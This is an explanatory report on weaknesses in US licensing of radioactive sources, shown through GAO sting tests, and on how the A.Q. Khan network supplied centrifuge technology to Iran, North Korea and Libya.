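For the 2007 test, GAO created two companies that existed only on paper, according to its Senate testimony, *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007). One applied to the NRC from West Virginia, and the other applied to Maryland, which issues its own licenses for radioactive material. The NRC's examiner had a list of 12 possible checks, such as an internet search for the company, but could skip them if nothing seemed suspicious. After nine days the examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the equipment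 to the company's office between jobs. GAO made the promise, although the company had no office. When an NRC employee asked to speak to the applicant's boss, the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes and came back pretending to be the boss, according to PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007).

The license arrived within 28 days. It allowed five portable gauges, which builders use to measure soil moisture and density. GAO removed the limit from its copy and arranged to buy 45 gauges from two suppliers, one of which offered a volume discount. GAO then cancelled the orders. Kutz and colleagues noted that one supplier routinely read the license without confirming its terms with the NRC.

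GAO withdrew its application after Maryland's examiner said she would visit the company before granting a license. The visit was part of a seven-month process, according to PBS News Hour, so the better check also meant a much longer wait for honest applicants in Maryland. Most of that wait was probably unnecessary for catching GAO, since a single visit would have shown that the company had no office.

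The NRC suspended the licensing program while it worked out what to change, then began requiring new applicants to receive a visit or come in for a meeting. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said, "We've fixed the problem," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. The NRC (2007) also played down the danger, comparing the radiation from the bomb GAO had described to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reported that an independent panel found GAO had known every step the NRC would take, because the NRC published its procedures.

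### Empty offices

GAO next tested whether the visits worked. In 2015 it set up three companies, rented space for each and applied to one NRC office and two states. Each company sought a license for a category 3 source just below the threshold for category 2, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). GAO left the rented space empty and expected visiting officials to reject the applications when they saw it, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

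The NRC office and one state refused a license after their visits. In the other state, the reviewer accepted the company's assurances and gave it the license at the end of the visit. GAO ordered one source with the genuine license and a second with an altered copy, and both sellers were ready to deliver. GAO didn't take delivery of either source, but together they would have reached category 2.

Three attempts, one of them successful, are too few to show how often fraud would succeed. If the attempts were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. GAO had also made the fraud easy to spot. That makes the reviewer's mistake worse and the two refusals less impressive, since a criminal who furnished the office might have succeeded more often.

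The NRC said that one state had failed to follow the procedure. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, wrote that the state's licensing staff had skipped required steps, while the officials who refused GAO had completed them. The state revoked the license, and regulators across the country retrained their staff by December 2015. The NRC also told the states to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith. According to ASIS International, the NRC had already dropped that presumption after the 2007 test, so the change had evidently not reached everyone. In 2019 the NRC clarified its rules to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, and GAO accepted this as an adequate response to its recommendation on visits.

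### Forged licenses

In the test published in 2022, GAO bypassed the regulator. It set up five shell companies, with websites, in four states and used forged licenses, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American vendors accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped category 3 material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators met each shipment and refused it, so it went straight back to the seller.

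A more careful foreign vendor phoned the state regulator to ask whether the license was real. The regulator saw that it was forged and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. American rules did not require the vendor to check, and it risked losing a sale by doing so.

Across the three tests, regulators granted two of five applications, while sellers accepted five of six altered or forged licenses. These numbers are too small for firm percentages, but the sellers' check appears to have been weaker. Regulators can improve their reviews by training staff and visiting applicants, but a seller may miss a forgery even after reading the license carefully.

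GAO's results show that a buyer might get around the controls on the most dangerous sources by combining smaller purchases. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities on a single license, because sellers of these must verify the buyer's license with the regulator or through an NRC system. Its results therefore do not show that the controls on those quantities are equally weak.

GAO found that a forged license worked, but it and the NRC disagree about how much this matters. The NRC mainly counts deaths and early injuries from radiation, which would be few. GAO also counts evacuation and cleanup, and cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington in which less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material caused $156 million in cleanup and other costs. The NRC replied that GAO looked at consequences without considering how likely an attack was. That is a fair criticism of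 GAO's risk estimate, but it does not rebut the finding about the forged license.

Thieves may not need to forge a license to get radioactive material. NRC officials told GAO of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material since 1990. In one, in 2019, an Arizona technician with access to the material at work stole three devices from a licensed employer and, according to a court filing, intended to release the material at a mall. Police arrested the technician after a two-hour standoff.

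### The rule on checking licenses

After the 2022 test, the NRC agreed that sellers should have to verify category 3 licenses. It could have ordered this immediately but preferred to go through the normal rulemaking process. In December 2022, the staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule that would have made sellers check each license in the NRC's verification system or with the authority that issued it.

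The NRC's commissioners split two to two on a proposed rule on radioactive source security and accountability, so it failed. The agency's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) announced the end of the rulemaking that April. Another tie, in 2009, had blocked a plan to add category 3 sources to the national tracking system.

As of July 2026, a seller could still meet the legal requirement by reading a copy of the buyer's license, without calling the regulator, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of byproduct material*. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, listed the security of these sources among the problems still open in June. A bill before Congress would make the NRC consider economic damage in its rules, but GAO reported that it was still in committee as of February 2026.

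The NRC has made some progress toward making licenses harder to forge. It plans to add features such as QR codes, though a code would help only if sellers scanned it. The NRC postponed this work so that it could upgrade the verification system first. GAO's status page for *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* gives early 2027 as the expected completion date.

A rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in May would let users of portable gauges, the kind of device in the 2007 test, register for a "standard general license" instead of applying for an individual one. They would pay a fee and certify that they understood the requirements. This would move these gauges from licensing toward registration. The NRC argues that individual licenses for these gauges are nearly identical. It would cap how much material each user could hold and inspect users as it does now, but inspections after registration may come too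 late to catch a sham company.

### What "reliable" can mean

The known failures are a minimum, because regulators have no record of deceptions that succeeded. It is also hard to credit the successes to licensing alone, because there are no similar unlicensed American power companies to compare with the licensed ones.

It is still fair to call licensing reliable for large, visible operators, in the sense that they usually keep to their conditions and the regulator can stop and punish them when it finds a breach. Davis-Besse barely meets that standard. But the regulator does not always know the state of a plant, because much of its information comes from the licensee, and NUMEC shows that it does not always know exactly where all the material is.

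The claim is weaker for the more than 20,000 holders of material licenses, many of whom have little to lose. Here reliability depends on how well someone checks the applicant or buyer. Site visits stopped two of GAO's five applications, and the prospect of a visit stopped a third, in Maryland. For category 3 purchases, the equivalent check is a call to the regulator, but American law still lets the seller decide whether to make it.

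## How did the Khan network operate beyond the reach of licensing?

The network began at a company that worked on secret centrifuges with government approval. Khan had come from Pakistan to study in Europe in 1961, and in May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to make fuel for their power plants. He worked on strengthening centrifuge parts so that the machines could spin faster. His thesis supervisor had recommended him. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defense research institute, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him.

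### A leak from a cleared contractor

Khan needed a security clearance to work at FDO. The company obtained a limited one for him on the grounds that he had lived in Europe for years and had a Dutch wife. She was in fact a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. In *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952*, a British government paper, Shepherd (1979) passed on a different complaint, that the clearance had rested on Khan's stated intention to apply for Dutch citizenship, which he never did.

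Khan's clearance did not cover Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but he visited it within a week of starting work and many times afterward, with his employer's consent. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that the plant had him translate documents on two German centrifuge designs in late 1974, and that he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Breivik and Toft report that Pakistan told him to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more.

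Frits Veerman, a technician and photographer who shared a workroom with Khan, discovered that Khan was copying secret documents on a large scale. Veerman told their employer, which ordered him to keep quiet and later dismissed him, according to van Oudenhoven-van der Zee (2023). In 2020 the Dutch authority for whistleblowers found that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports. The Dutch interior minister accepted that finding in a letter to parliament but found no sign that the government had also harmed him (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022). The minister acknowledged that after more than 40 years investigators could no longer check everything.

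In October 1975 the Dutch authorities had FDO move Khan away from enrichment work, reportedly because he had asked suspicious questions at a trade show. He left for Pakistan in December. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1979), a British MP suggested that knowing where to buy parts was possibly the most important thing Khan had gained. Pakistan had little industry of its own, so it could not have made much from the blueprints alone.

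Exactly what he took is less certain. The Dutch government's public report of 1980 said that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on Dutch nuclear history. But the report found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The same website says the public version left out a conclusion from the original 1979 report, that Khan had also obtained parts of a more advanced design. The government later released the original as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (2005).

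In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, the case concerned two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and prosecutors did not try again. Khan maintained that he had used only published information. No court convicted him of copying the designs, but the machines are good evidence that he did. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that when inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003, they recognized a Dutch design with distinctive changes.

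The theft happened despite formal security rules at Almelo that Breivik and Toft describe as very strict, though they say the staff had a relaxed attitude to them. Afterward Urenco blamed FDO, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco. A license can control a company like FDO, which had valuable government-backed work to lose. Khan had no such stake in the company's future, and FDO silenced the employee who tried to report him. Stricter supervision of FDO might well have prevented the theft, so this is the only stage of the story where ordinary licensing conditions could have been the main safeguard.

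Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his job. American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the surveillance could continue. Laufer says this happened twice, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the designs were already in Pakistan. Breivik and Toft seem to place it before Khan left the Netherlands. If so, the two governments let him take the designs while they waited to learn more.

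### Buying for Pakistan

Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for the electrical equipment that controls centrifuge motors. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory, independent of the country's atomic energy commission. The laboratory ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta and was renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981.

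Khan bought through what Albright and Hinderstein call an illicit procurement network, a group of buyers, brokers, makers and shippers that obtains controlled goods by concealing their use or destination. In the early years the buyers often had little need to conceal either. Two Dutch companies, for example, delivered 6,200 unfinished tubes for centrifuge rotors. Breivik and Toft report that the Dutch authorities asked the companies not to deliver the tubes but had no specific export ban to invoke, and that the companies did not want to lose so large an order.

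The problem was apparently enforcement as well as the law. In 1980, a Dutch energy official told the US embassy that one Dutch supplier, Van Doorne Transmissie, knew its tubes were going to Pakistan. According to the embassy's cable, held by the National Security Archive, customs had admitted negligence and been reprimanded. A court acquitted both Van Doorne and FDO in 1984.

Governments could add an item to their control lists once they learned that Pakistan wanted it, but by then Pakistan might already have a supply. Britain opened an investigation after an attempt to buy motor-control equipment there with specifications that suited only centrifuges. As controls tightened, Pakistan bought through embassies, front companies, false end users and Pakistanis living abroad. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, summarizes a study of the trade by the International Institute for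 Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. According to the study, weak export controls were to blame, as was the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they did not sell, others would.

Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since they were students in Delft, was one of the most persistent suppliers. He claimed to have worked with perhaps 1,000 European companies. A Dutch court sentenced him to 12 months in prison in 1985 for illegal exports, yet through the 1990s his firms sent Pakistan an average of one shipment a week. Export officials warned him several times not to send particular items, and he ignored them. In December 2005 a court gave him four months and a large fine for later exports, and he appealed. Slebos said he was proud of having prevented wars. Ignoring the warnings was also less risky for him because, as a trader who bought from other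 companies, he had no expensive plant that the government could shut down.

The United States could apply more pressure because Pakistan depended on its aid. It cut off economic and military aid in April 1979 over the Kahuta plant. Nine months later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally and offered to waive the sanctions. According to Mian, stopping the bomb program remained a lower priority than the alliance for ten years.

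### From buyer to seller

By the mid-1980s Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge type, the P-1, with a faster one, the P-2. Khan had P-1 machines and parts to spare, and he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's own program needed. Western intelligence noticed the extra orders but, according to Breivik and Toft, did not understand them because it believed Khan was working only for Pakistan. In 1987 he or his associates made their first known offer, to Iran.

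The controls of the time were badly suited to catching this change. An official in Germany or Switzerland could examine an order from Pakistan and perhaps refuse it. But if the goods reached Pakistan, only Pakistan's government could check whether they left again. Suppliers also could not easily tell an order for Pakistan's program from one for resale.

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, list Khan's motives as money, pan-Islamism, hostility to Western controls and a wish to keep foreign suppliers in business. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published technical papers with details that Western governments kept secret. The papers may have served as advertising. KRL later advertised more openly, for example with a promotional film that investigators found in Libya.

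At first the network sold mainly what Pakistan no longer wanted, but that was not enough for Libya, which ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each has about 100 different parts, so the order called for:

10,000 centrifuges × 100 parts = 1,000,000 parts

The network decided to have its goods made outside Pakistan. Khan could then broker sales of goods that never entered the country, so even an honest Pakistani customs service would have missed much of the trade.

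### The intermediaries

The know-how came from Pakistan, a few intermediaries placed the orders, and workshops in several countries made the parts. Albright and Hinderstein consider the network's library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. A competent machinist with a drawing can make a part without knowing what it is for. Breivik and Toft report that the IAEA had traced 30 companies in 30 countries by March 2006. Slebos claimed 1,000, but he was counting suppliers to Pakistan, many of which may have broken no law.

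B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organized orders, shipping and payments. He met Khan through his family's company, which had sold air conditioners to KRL. Much of the published detail about the network comes from Tahir's statements to Malaysian police, reported by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Tahir said that Khan first asked for his help in 1994 or 1995, to send used centrifuges to Iran through Dubai, and that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Malaysia detained him without trial. In June 2008 an official said he no longer needed to be held but did not say whether investigators thought him innocent, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

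Tahir described a loose network without a rigid hierarchy or a head. The US Department of State's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), which announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies, says that Khan led it. Both descriptions may be partly true. The European members were independent traders who had dealt with Khan for years, and he could not give them orders. But they had little to sell to Libya without the designs from Pakistan. Tahir also had a reason to play down the hierarchy, because he was near the top of it. The United States kept him under sanctions until December 2019, according to Visual Compliance's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu BSA Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions Imposed* (2019).

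Peter Griffin, a British trader, admits he sold Pakistan everything he legally could for two decades. When British customs investigators asked whether he knew he was helping a weapons program, he replied that the world was safer if everyone had "a big stick." He denies any part in the later sales to other countries, but Tahir told police that Griffin had planned a workshop where Libya would make centrifuge parts, supplied machines for it and sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin's company in Dubai, Gulf Technical Industries, appears in shipping papers from the Malaysian factory.

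British and Emirati investigations of Griffin ended without prosecution, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had reported a guilty finding against him in Malaysia. The United States still sanctioned him and his son Paul in 2009. His sales to Pakistan are undisputed, but the public case that he knowingly helped Libya rests largely on Tahir's account. The Malaysian police found one piece of possible support, a note from March 2001 with what they took to be his signature. It recommended machinery for the Malaysian factory, including a model that the factory later bought.

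The Tinners were a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and, according to the police report, had parts made at several European companies and sent to Dubai. His son Marco's company supplied machine tools to the Malaysian factory, and his other son, Urs, worked there as a technical consultant. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three, but none had to serve more time in prison. Urs has said he helped end Libya's nuclear program.

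### The factory in Malaysia

Tahir first planned to make parts in Turkey, then chose Scomi Precision Engineering, a new Malaysian company with a factory near Kuala Lumpur and about 30 permanent staff. He presented the order as parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. According to the police report, it was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. Laufer gives the value as $13 million, as do Breivik and Toft, probably because someone mistook ringgit for dollars.

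Urs Tinner arrived in April 2002 and set up the machines. Staff told police that he took back each drawing once they had finished the part, and that he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, the month the cargo for Libya was seized, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

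Albright and Hinderstein write that Scomi made 15 percent of the components destined for Libya. This figure fits Scomi's share of the kinds of parts better than its share of the total number of pieces. Factory records listed 14 of the roughly 100 kinds of parts in a centrifuge, but the 25,000 or so pieces seized on the BBC China were only about 2.5 percent of a million. Scomi made none of the rotating parts, which are the hardest to manufacture.

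Export controls could have applied at several points, but most of the transactions were legal. The metal came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and was not a controlled item. The parts fell outside Malaysia's nuclear licensing law, and Malaysia had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Additional Protocol. The police argued in their report that any duty to report the metal would have fallen on Germany. Japan's export law did apply to some of the equipment, and four executives of the Japanese company Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia.

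A catch-all control might have covered the parts, but only if someone had suspected their use. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the parts and said they could fit into many industrial or household devices. The board's experts said they could not have identified the parts without already knowing about the network. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Scomi's managers were fooled.

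The police cleared the company within about three months. The case was awkward for them because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in Scomi's parent company, and the prime minister had publicly called the parts "generic" while the police were still investigating, as Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reported. The United States took a different view and sanctioned two Scomi managers. The US Department of State's *Imposition of Sanctions on Persons Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Proliferation* (2009) found that those it named had contributed "with requisite knowledge." In 2011 the United States lifted the sanctions on one of the two, Shah Hakim Zain. Neither finding came from a trial, so it remains unclear whether anyone in Scomi's management knew.

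### Workshops in South Africa and Turkey

Malaysia lacked a relevant law, but South Africa and Turkey, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had promised to control this kind of trade. Workshops in Turkey assembled centrifuge motors and power supplies from imported parts. In South Africa, the company Tradefin built equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and removing it. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that neither country had properly implemented its export laws.

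South Africa's and Turkey's membership in the group even helped the network. Other members trusted the two countries to control their own exports, so companies there could import equipment from those members with almost no checks on its final use. A German exporter, for example, could sell to a Turkish workshop much more easily than to Libya.

The South African suppliers knew more than Scomi's machinists apparently did. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer at another South African company, worked on the same project. He told the journalist Steve Coll that he realized two years into the work that the customers must be in the Middle East (Perkovich 2006, *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*).

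Geiges was three years from retirement and thought he could either do the work or report it to the authorities. He expected to lose his job and part of his pension if he reported it, and he feared looking foolish if the work turned out to be legal. Veerman's experience at FDO suggests these fears were reasonable. Many export controls depend on someone like Geiges coming forward, because an inspector who sees one piece of equipment knows much less than the engineer who builds it.

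### Dubai

The network's workshops usually sent their products to Dubai under false end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods and for what. Companies there repackaged the goods and sent them on to Libya. Dubai was useful because it handled a lot of ordinary trade and its free zone put few meaningful controls on shipments. Most of the equipment found in Libya had passed through the city, some of it more than once.

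The paperwork for Scomi's exports revealed little about where the goods were going. The factory made four shipments to a Dubai trading company between December 2002 and August 2003, and police found no document that mentioned Libya. A delivery note from August 2002 was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but Urs Tinner had the goods sent to a different Dubai company. A Malaysian official who checked the certificate against the shipping papers would have found that both described parts for Dubai. To discover the deception, someone would have had to visit the buyer, as licensing officials later visited the GAO's sham companies, or follow the goods when they left Dubai.

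Malaysia had no authority in Dubai, and the United Arab Emirates saw a trading company receive boxes of metal parts and ship them out. Albright and Hinderstein write that even reports under the Additional Protocol would not necessarily have helped, because a state that believes a false description of its exports does not know it has anything to report.

### What Pakistan's governments knew

KRL belonged to the Pakistani state and had no license that a regulator could revoke. Pakistan had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it had never let IAEA inspectors into its centrifuge plants. Programs under its defense ministry were exempt from normal export controls. KRL could use cargo planes, and customs did not inspect its imports or exports. Only the Pakistani government could therefore have stopped a shipment at the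 source, but how much its leaders knew is disputed.

In a televised confession in February 2004, Khan took sole responsibility and denied that any government had authorized the sales. He later retracted the confession. Pakistan's government maintains that he acted for his own gain. He did become rich, with several luxury estates in Pakistan, a villa in Iran and a hotel in Mali. In 2000 Pakistani investigators found large sums in the personal accounts of several KRL scientists, and the government said that they had acted as individuals. Khan's superiors had let him spend without limit and ask few people for permission so that he could evade foreign controls. He could have used the same freedom to deceive them.

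General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's ruler, argued that Khan had mostly passed on knowledge, which is impossible to detect as it leaves. This poorly explains the containers of centrifuges sent to Iran. It better explains the Libyan order, since most of those parts came from workshops abroad, but some hardware for Libya also came from Pakistan. Tahir told police that Khan had said centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 or 2002. Musharraf had removed Khan from KRL in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions about nuclear sales were a critical factor. If Tahir's dates are right, at least one delivery may have left Pakistan after its government had become suspicious enough to act.

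The evidence on Iran points to the army. Henry Rowen, a former Pentagon official, says the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough American support. Robert Oakley, then the US ambassador, says Beg spoke in 1991 of an understanding with Iran to trade Pakistani nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. Beg calls Rowen's account a lie. But he has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were outdated. Beg had good reason to deny this, so his admission is better evidence than either American's memory. The admission shows that the head of the army knew of at least one transfer, but not that he ordered it.

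Civilian leaders may have known less than the military. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister at the time, said that she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the military must have known what was going on. Beg said that civilian leaders controlled Khan, but he had refused to let Bhutto into KRL on the grounds that she did not need to know. Khan claimed both that two people close to Bhutto had pressed him to sell to Iran and that army officers had approved the transfers.

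In 1999 the Pakistani government advertised procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. The next year, KRL staff handed out brochures for nuclear products at an arms exhibition in Karachi and said that the government had approved everything on offer. Pakistani intelligence said that the brochures were fakes, but Breivik and Toft find this unconvincing because of the earlier advertisement. The advertisement suggests that the government was willing to sell some of this technology. But it described an official procedure, so it does not show that the government approved Khan's secret sales.

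Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistan's government is most likely to have known about or approved the transfers to North Korea. Khan made at least 13 trips there, with military personnel from KRL, while Pakistan was acquiring North Korean missiles and short of foreign currency. That makes a swap of centrifuge technology for missiles plausible. Khan has said that General Jehangir Karamat, the army chief at the time, knew of such a deal. Karamat denies it, and Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid money for the missiles.

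The IISS study concludes that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, to degrees that varied with the circumstances. This fits the evidence better than the view that he acted only for the government or only for himself. Senior officers probably knew about some of the dealings with Iran and North Korea, but the evidence that officials approved the Libyan sales is much weaker. Whatever they knew, successive Pakistani governments protected Khan by denying for almost two decades that Pakistani scientists were involved in illicit trade and by obstructing investigations. The United States rarely pressed Pakistan on the matter, because it often had other priorities there and was unwilling or unable to share enough evidence.

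Pakistan was still refusing to let the IAEA or the United States question Khan directly in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association. It had let the IAEA send him written questions, but Pakistani officials passed on the answers, and some questions reportedly went unanswered. His daughter Dina said in 2006 that the family outside Pakistan had his written account of events and would release it only if he was killed or disappeared.

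## What did Iran, North Korea and Libya gain from the network?

Libya ordered far more from the network than any other customer but never got an enrichment plant running. Iran and North Korea seem to have bought much less, and both later built their own plants.

The evidence is best for the sales to Libya, which gave up its weapons program in December 2003 and then opened its sites and described its payments. Iran answered the IAEA's questions slowly and incompletely. North Korea denied everything, and in 2006 Albright and Hinderstein noted that the IAEA was not actively investigating Khan's dealings there.

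The IAEA could not check every claim, even for Libya. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA's summary of its Libyan investigation, calls a statement "consistent" if it fits everything the agency found, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little information to confirm it but knew of nothing credible against it. The table uses "confirmed" for what the IAEA verified or reported as fact.

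| | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Offer in 1987 (Iran's word and one handwritten page); deliveries in 1994–1996 (confirmed) | Around 2000 (intelligence and Pakistan's word) | Offer in 1984, deal by 1991 (word of Libya and network members); deliveries from 1997 (confirmed) |
| Goods | Parts of two centrifuges in 1987 (Iran's word); P-1 equipment in the mid-1990s (confirmed) | About two dozen centrifuges (intelligence and Pakistan's word) | 20 P-1 machines and parts for 200 more, two P-2 machines, many P-2 parts but none that rotate (confirmed) |
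| Documents | P-1 drawings in 1987 (Iran's word); P-2 drawings in 1996 (confirmed) | Unknown; some analysts suspect a weapon design | P-1 drawings in 1991 (Libya's word); weapon documents (confirmed) |
| Safeguards | Agreement in force since 1974; Additional Protocol signed in 2003 but never in force | Agreement in force from 1992; announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003; no inspectors since 2009 | Agreement in force since 1980; Additional Protocol in force since 2006 |
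| Result | Nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, which air strikes disabled in June 2025 (think tank's estimate from IAEA reports) | Enrichment plants at two sites, still expanding (satellite images) | No complete group of working centrifuges (Libya's account, which the IAEA accepted) |

### Libya

Libya had a nuclear program before it dealt with Khan. It imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, and from the early 1980s a foreign expert helped its technicians work on a centrifuge. The expert left in 1992, and by Libya's account the team never produced a working machine. Libya turned down Khan's first offer, which he made in January 1984 to a senior official who thought the country lacked the people and the industry for enrichment.

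Talks resumed in 1989 and led to a deal on the P-1, called the L-1 in IAEA reports on Libya. In January 1991 Libya received drawings and some components, which its officials thought were worth less than they had paid. The Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya the next year, and much of the equipment the country had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

Libya left these contacts out of the history it gave the IAEA in December 2003, which dated the start of the centrifuge purchases to the mid-1990s. Members of the network told the agency about the contacts in early 2007, and Libya then supplied the details. Crail writes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not point to an attempt to keep a weapons capability. But even though inspectors already had more access in Libya than any agreement required, they still needed testimony from members of the network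 to date the relationship correctly.

In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges to Libya and parts for another 200. By Libya's account, its technicians first ran a single machine successfully by October 2000. They then began to build three cascades, which are groups of centrifuges that pass the gas from one machine to the next. The cascades were to have 92 machines in all (9, 19 and 64), fewer than half of the 220 that Libya had received whole or in parts. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

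Meanwhile Libya had ordered a much bigger plant. Two P-2 centrifuges (L-2 in the IAEA's reports) arrived in September 2000, and Albright and Hinderstein write that one of them was unfit for enriching uranium. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s, later raised the number to 10,000, and added the other equipment the plant needed. It also bought a workshop to make its own centrifuge parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of this size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. They date the order to the late 1990s, but the IAEA, which examined payment and shipping records, places it after the first two machines arrived.

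Libya began to receive P-2 parts in large quantities in December 2002. When it gave up the program a year later, it had received none of the rotating parts, so it could not have completed a single centrifuge from the order. That may not have been Libya's fault, since the Malaysian factory made no rotating parts and the network may have had trouble finding anyone who could make them.

Libya also needed uranium in gas form. It asked the network for about 20 tonnes and received about 2. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the route of the cylinders that carried the uranium but could not confirm where the uranium came from.

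In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the documents included drawings of nearly all of an old Chinese warhead, which would not have fitted on Libya's missiles. Libya said it had done nothing with them. Inspectors visited military institutes and workshops, found no sign of weapon development, and concluded that Libya lacked the capability to make the components. The IAEA judged Libya's statement "not inconsistent", because it is hard to prove that nobody studied a set of documents.

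Libya paid a lot for all this. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, retells a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When it put this figure to the Libyans, they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

Libya had at least one illicit source besides Khan. In the 1980s another intermediary obtained designs for several plants, including one to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA traced some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. They had known that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but they had not known who the client was. A government told the IAEA that nobody had issued a license to export such technology to Libya. Crail reports that an official close to the IAEA confirmed to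 reporters that the companies involved were German.

Libya had a safeguards agreement throughout these years. The IAEA's list of breaches includes importing uranium without reporting it and failing to provide design information on the pilot centrifuge plant in time. The list does not include buying centrifuges, since a basic agreement mainly covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it.

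### Iran

The main evidence of what the network offered Iran in 1987 is one handwritten page, which Iran showed inspectors in January 2005. According to the IAEA (2006), the page lists a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a "complete plant", and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA (2005) that it had received only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges, and in November 2007 it gave the number as two. The page seems to date from 1987, but the IAEA had still not identified its author.

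Iran's account may be true, but the country had good reason to understate the purchase. The purchase was at least a state decision. The IAEA reported that, according to Iran, the president of the country's atomic energy organization decided to buy the technology and the prime minister endorsed the decision.

Some of the equipment that the embargo kept out of Libya ended up in Iran. In 1993 the network and Iran discussed a second sale. Iran said that the network had proposed it, but the IAEA could not confirm this. According to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network. It concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods and that they reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. By Iran's count, the two sides held 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999.

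In 1996 Iran received a full set of drawings for the P-2 centrifuge in Dubai. It told the IAEA that it did no work on them until 2002 because it lacked the scientific and technical ability to understand them. Inspectors doubted for some time that Iran would have left drawings of a better centrifuge unused for six years. Iran later supported part of its account with a copy of a 2002 contract for a private Iranian company to make a modified P-2.

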